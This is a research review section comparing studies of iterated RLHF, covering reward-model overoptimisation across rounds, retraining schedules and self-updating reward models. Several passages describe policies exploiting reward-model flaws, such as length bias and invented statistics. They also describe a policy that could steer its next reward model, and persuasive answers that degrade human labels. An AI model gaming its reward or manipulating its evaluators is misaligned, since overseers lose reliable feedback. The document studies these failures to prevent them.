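### Fresh responses and a fixed judge

Few outside groups could pay for human labels on that scale. *RLHF Workflow* therefore trained a reward model on public preference datasets and used it in place of human labelers. It trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy in three rounds, each with 20,000 new prompts. The current policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed a comparison. *RLHF Workflow* then used DPO to train the next policy on the comparisons from all rounds so far.

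They compared the result with an ordinary DPO model, which learned from comparisons collected before training. A language model judges the answers in both chat benchmarks below, and the first benchmark adjusts for answer length.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 10.2% | 5.6% |
| Ordinary DPO | 22.5% | 22.4% |
| Three rounds of DPO | 31.3% | 29.1% |

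Scores on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge changed little between the last two rows.

The policy generated new responses in each round, but the reward model, unlike Anthropic's, never changed. Any error it had at the start remained in the third round, and the new comparisons added no information about what people want. The policy's answers became significantly longer than the starting model's, which the researchers thought might reflect the reward model's bias towards length. They could raise the AlpacaEval score as high as 44.8 percent, but only with a large drop on the academic tests.

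The experiment therefore supports training on the current policy's responses, at least with DPO, but it did not test retraining a reward model. Unlike in Anthropic's recipe, each round continued from the previous round's policy instead of starting again. This halved the training time, and the team saw no loss of performance.

### Four rounds in simulation

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) extended Gao and colleagues' simulation to repeated rounds of RLHF. The gold reward model had 7 billion parameters and came from AlpacaFarm, a public framework for simulating human feedback. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the proxy reward models had 70 million.

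In each round, the latest policy gave two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labeled the better one. The team trained a new proxy on these labels, then used PPO to optimize a policy against it for 6,000 steps. The KL penalty was 0.0001, a tenth of Anthropic's, so it did little to constrain the policy. The team ran four rounds, usually with eight random seeds, and scored the policies on 2,000 other instructions.

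Anyone who repeats the cycle has to decide what to carry over from earlier rounds. Wolf and colleagues varied three such choices:

| Choice | Options tested |
|---|---|
| Comparisons for training the proxy | The latest round only; all rounds; an equal sample from each round, with the total kept constant |
| Reward for the policy | The latest proxy; the average score of all proxies so far; their lowest score; a single proxy with the average of their weights |
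| Starting point for the policy | The initial policy; the last round's policy; a point between the last round's starting and final weights |

When the team pooled all comparisons and restarted the policy each round, the gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed over successive rounds, and the policy reached a higher gold reward at a given KL divergence. In the first round, gold scores turned negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. By the fourth round, they stayed positive at that distance, however the team combined the comparisons. For most methods, the improvement had slowed by the third round.

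Pooling worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Wolf and colleagues attributed its advantage to the size of the pooled dataset, which by the fourth round was four times that of the others. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that more comparisons reduce overoptimization.

Using only the latest comparisons gives a better test of whether freshness matters. Every proxy then trained on the same number of comparisons, every policy started from the same place and the same gold model supplied the labels. The fourth round still did much better than the first, so the gain must have come from comparing a trained policy's responses instead of the initial policy's. Anthropic's crowdworkers might have improved with practice, but the gold model was fixed, so practice can't explain the gain in the simulation. Unfortunately, this is the only configuration the team ran with just four seeds.

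The equal-sample option also kept the number of training comparisons constant, and it improved with every round, which suggests that later rounds added a benefit beyond that of the first refresh. But the gold model had labeled 4,000 pairs by the end, even though each proxy was trained on only 1,000. No run in the study used all 4,000 labels in one or two large rounds, so the study can't show whether four small rounds are the best use of them.

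Combining the proxies themselves was less effective. With 70-million-parameter proxies, averaging their scores or weights did not clearly beat using the latest proxy alone. Each proxy was trained on a different policy's responses, so the older ones were scoring text unlike anything in their training data. With 160-million-parameter proxies, taking the average or lowest score worked much better and nearly matched pooling the comparisons by the fourth round.

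The policy's starting point mattered more. When each round continued from the last policy, KL divergence built up and the policy's responses became less varied. Policies that overoptimized in the second round did not recover, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting each round from weights between the old and new ones gave steady improvement on average, but the seeds that had overoptimized most still did not recover.

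In the simulation, no other combination beat pooling all the comparisons and restarting from the initial policy, as Anthropic did in 2022. Bai and colleagues had not tested the alternatives, so this result gives their choice a justification that their paper lacked. The drawback of restarting is that each round must repeat the previous round's optimization instead of building on it. Wolf and colleagues thought the intermediate starting point might catch up over more rounds, particularly with larger reward models.

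The success of continued training in *RLHF Workflow* doesn't contradict this. The paper used DPO, ran three rounds and kept the initial policy as the reference for its KL penalty. It also measured success by benchmark scores and had no gold reward that could reveal overoptimization.

Retraining reduced overoptimization in the simulation but did not eliminate it. Besides average scores, the researchers compared the distributions of proxy and gold scores, after rescaling each to mean zero and variance one. This comparison can reveal errors among the highest scores that don't show in an average. The two distributions grew apart again at high KL divergence in every round, and they did so fastest in the first round.

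### The k-round formula against the simulation

Gao and colleagues had predicted that splitting a total distance d into k rounds would add b × d × ln k to the gold reward. If d is fixed, the gain from each extra round shrinks. The second round adds 0.69 × b × d, the third 0.41 × b × d and the fourth 0.29 × b × d. The slowdown that Wolf and colleagues saw is compatible with that part of the prediction.

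The formula also predicts that the highest achievable gold reward will grow in proportion to the number of rounds, as long as the policy can move further each time. The simulation showed nothing like this. The formula assumes that each round starts where the last one ended, but the runs that did this performed worst. Their KL divergence accumulated across rounds, as Gao and colleagues had assumed, but their gold reward did not.

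These runs were a harsh test, because each round lasted a fixed number of steps and the first went far past its peak. By Gao and colleagues' formula, a round that goes more than e times its peak distance ends with less gold reward than it started with, and further rounds of the same length lower it further. Continued training might do better if each round stopped near its peak, and Wolf and colleagues recommend early stopping for anyone who doesn't restart. The loss of variety would still be a problem, which the formula leaves out by assuming that improvement is as easy to find in the fourth round as in the first.

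For restarted policies, the single-round formula, d(a − b ln d), is a better guide, with b shrinking at each retraining. A smaller b would raise the peak and move it to a larger d, which is roughly what the restarted runs showed. Wolf and colleagues did not fit either formula, so how fast b falls from round to round is unknown.

These results all come from small models. The policy was less than a hundredth the size of Anthropic's largest model, and a 70-million-parameter proxy may stop improving after three rounds because it is too small to learn more.

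### When the policy shapes its next judge

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that retraining, usually presented as a cure for overoptimization, can also make matters worse. The policy generates the responses used to train the next reward model, so changes in those responses affect how that model will score the policy later. PPO ignores this effect because it treats the current reward model as fixed.

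They describe the situation as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds as well as it can. The policy moves first by choosing what kind of responses to write. The reward model responds by fitting the labels that those responses receive. A policy that took this response into account would maximize

effective score = r(x, y) + ⟨ḡ, I(x, y)⟩

where r(x, y) is the current reward model's score for response y to prompt x. The vector I(x, y) describes how the reward model's parameters would shift if y had slightly more weight in its training data. The vector ḡ describes how the average score of the policy's responses changes with those parameters. Their product therefore estimates how much training on this response would raise or lower the scores that the policy can expect from its next judge. Standard iterated RLHF uses only r(x, y).

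Calculating the second term exactly would require inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter in the reward model. Gauthier and colleagues replaced it with an approximation that considers only how training on a response would change that response's own score. For a reward model trained to match numerical ratings, the approximation is

correction = −(r − U) × ‖∇r‖²

U is the response's true value, and ‖∇r‖² measures how strongly one training step on the response would move its score. Suppose an answer with an invented statistic has a score of 3 and a true value of 1, while an honest answer has 2.5 for both. If ‖∇r‖² is 1 and the correction has a weight of 0.5, the first answer's effective score falls to 2 and the honest answer's stays at 2.5. Without the correction, the policy would learn to invent statistics. The researchers call the method foresighted policy optimization.

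The approximation may be safer than the formula it replaces. Under the exact formula, a policy can also gain by writing responses whose labels lead the next reward model to overrate its *other* responses. A policy that accounts for how the reward model learns might then steer it in a harmful direction. The approximation removes this incentive by counting only a response's effect on its own score.

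Retraining can make errors worse, partly because a simple reward model may be unable to fit people's preferences everywhere at once. Honest labels on the policy's latest responses should lower the scores of any that were overrated, but this correction can distort the scores of other responses. In small neural-network experiments, Gauthier and colleagues found that collapse was particularly likely when the reward model lacked the capacity to represent the true reward. A larger reward model could greatly improve ordinary retraining, which is another reason to prefer large reward models, besides their accuracy on a fixed dataset.

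In the main small-scale test, the policy had to find the highest point of a single peak in a ten-dimensional space. The reward model was a small network that received five new samples in each of 4,000 iterations and trained on only the latest 50. Under standard retraining, the policy first moved towards the peak and then drifted away. With the correction, it settled at the peak.

This comparison favours the new method, because its correction gives the policy information about U, the true reward, which RLHF is supposed to work without. The standard method's reward model also used no data older than ten iterations, whereas Anthropic trained its preference models on all the comparisons collected up to that point.

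The team then trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 policy for 500 iterations. In each iteration, the policy wrote eight responses to a prompt and trained on the highest-scoring one, with or without a correction. Another copy of Llama 3.2 stood in for the human judge. The team trained only the final layer of the reward model, which limited its capacity and so made collapse more likely.

One version of the correction again used the simulated judge's preferences when choosing among the eight responses. The other didn't need them and instead used the change in the reward model's preferences after the latest retraining. It assumed that if retraining had just lowered the reward model's preference for a response, the reward model probably still overrated it. Qwen3.5-9B, a larger model from another family, compared the final policies' answers to 817 questions designed to draw out false beliefs.

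| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction with access to the judge, against standard retraining | 440 | 256 | 121 |
| Correction without access, against standard retraining | 242 | 201 | 374 |
| Correction with access, against correction without | 446 | 232 | 139 |

The middle row is the fair test, and its result is weak. The p-value is 0.029 one-sided and 0.057 two-sided. It also reflects only the variation between questions, so another training run might come out differently. The mathematical point is more convincing than the remedy. Ordinary RLHF does leave out the policy's effect on its next judge, but how much harm this does in a large system is still unknown.

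Honest human labels can also carry a bias forward. People may prefer a slanted response because it is better written, which teaches the next reward model to reward the slant. Later rounds seem to reduce such a bias only with some loss of quality.

### Reward models that learn during training

People need days to label a batch of comparisons, while the policy changes at every training step. Two methods published in 2026 update the reward model during reinforcement learning without new labels.

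Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, give the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the activations the policy computes as it processes a response. They had found that two responses with the same preference label tend to have more similar hidden states than two with different labels. Their method, R2M, adds a small module that combines these hidden states with the reward model's representation of the text.

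After each policy update, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt and treats them as a new comparison. It then trains the added module and the scoring layer to widen the gap between the two scores, leaving the rest of the reward model unchanged. This means the updates take little enough compute to run at every step.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy scored 28.4 percent on length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 34.5 percent with R2M. Updating only the scoring layer, without the hidden states, gave 31.0 percent, and replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered the score to 25.4 percent. The R2M policy moved further from its starting point in KL divergence than the ordinary policy did, but its answers were about 8 percent shorter, so it was not simply exploiting a bias toward longer answers. On a test set of AI-labeled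 preferences, the reward model's accuracy rose from 72.3 percent to between 77 and 79 percent.

The gains are surprising because the reward model supplies its own labels. If it wrongly favours answers with invented links, it will give them the highest scores, and the update will strengthen that preference. Self-labelling can also damage calibration, because each new comparison treats the higher-scoring response as the certain winner. Training on it pushes the scores further apart, even if people are almost evenly divided between the two responses. Any improvement has to come from information already in the policy or the reward model that the scores did not yet reflect.

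In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of self-labeling separately. They started with a 3-billion-parameter reward model that averaged 76.0 on six benchmarks. Training it on pairs of the responses it had scored highest and lowest left the average at 76.0 or 76.1, depending on the policy. They argue that this method forces the scores apart even when the two responses are equally good, so the reward model learns to rely on superficial differences.

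The paper's own method, SAVE, adds a second output that predicts the average score of the policy's responses to a prompt. Responses that score well above the prediction become good examples, and those that score well below it become bad ones. Early in training, SAVE ignores responses that score close to the prediction, then gradually includes more of them. After each reward model update, the policy trains on the revised scores.

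| Training of the reward model | Average with a Qwen2.5-3B policy | Average with a Qwen3-4B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| More training on existing comparisons | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| SAVE, with the policy frozen | 76.4 | 76.5 |
| SAVE, with the policy improving | 76.7 | 77.3 |
| Same, but with the group's actual average in place of the prediction | 69.0 | 68.6 |

The first two rows involve no policy. The third and fourth compare old and fresh responses under the same method. Fresh responses added 0.3 points in one case and 0.8 in the other, about half the total gain or slightly more. These differences are small, and one of the six benchmarks declined with the weaker policy. Self-training can also go wrong easily. In the last row, a seemingly minor change to SAVE lowered the average by about eight points.

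Wang, Wu and colleagues also ran R2M in their own setup, with a smaller reward model than Huang and colleagues used. Both teams used GRPO for the results below. Their gains can be compared, but their absolute scores can't, because the teams measured their policies against different reference answers.

| Team | Policy | AlpacaEval 2 without R2M | With R2M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 22.7% | 25.8% |
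| Huang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 29.5% | 35.6% |
| Wang, Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 17.5% |
| Wang, Wu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 51.7% | 52.0% |

R2M helped in all four cases, though much less when a competing team ran it. SAVE did somewhat better than R2M in that team's tests, reaching 17.9 and 53.3 percent.

Wang, Wu and colleagues got the best length-adjusted results by using the final reward model from a SAVE run to train a new policy from scratch. The new policies scored 20.2 and 54.2 percent, more than those trained alongside the changing reward model. Wolf and colleagues had also found that restarting the policy worked better than continuing with one shaped by earlier, weaker reward models.

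### Human and simulated judgments

The experiments with the best controls are also the ones furthest from human feedback.

| Study | Source of the labels in each round | Judge of the final policies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Human annotators | People, GPT-4 and reward models |
| RLHF Workflow | A fixed reward model | Language models and standard tests |
| Wolf and colleagues | A gold reward model | The same gold reward model |
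| Gauthier and colleagues (language-model test) | A small language model | A larger language model |
| Huang and colleagues | The reward model's own scores | Automatic benchmarks |
| Wang, Wu and colleagues | The reward model's own scores | Language models |

Only Meta collected new human judgments in each round, but it did not run a comparison that isolates the effect of retraining. Bai and colleagues' controlled run in 2022 had confounds, but it is still the best evidence from human judgments among the experiments described here.

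The simulations probably overstate the benefits of retraining in some ways. A gold model applies the same standard in the fourth round as in the first. Human labelers can tire, and their standards can drift, as Ziegler and colleagues found when raters got used to a changing policy. A policy that learns to sound convincing may also make people's judgments less accurate just as its responses become harder to assess. If that happens, later rounds of human data will be less reliable than earlier ones, and pooling all the rounds with equal weight may no longer be the best choice.

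The simulations may be too pessimistic in other respects. A 70-million-parameter proxy has far less capacity to learn from new comparisons than a 52-billion-parameter preference model, and a thousand comparisons a round is less than a quarter of what Anthropic collected each week.

None of these experiments varied how often the models were retrained while keeping the number of labels fixed. Meta and Anthropic retrained about once a week, Wolf and colleagues retrained after every 6,000 PPO steps, and the two self-labeling methods retrained at every step. Frequent retraining keeps the comparisons close to the current policy, but each round has fewer new labels, and a restarted policy has to repeat its training more often. Anthropic may have chosen a weekly schedule as much because of how quickly crowdworkers could supply comparisons as because of any evidence that a week was the right interval.
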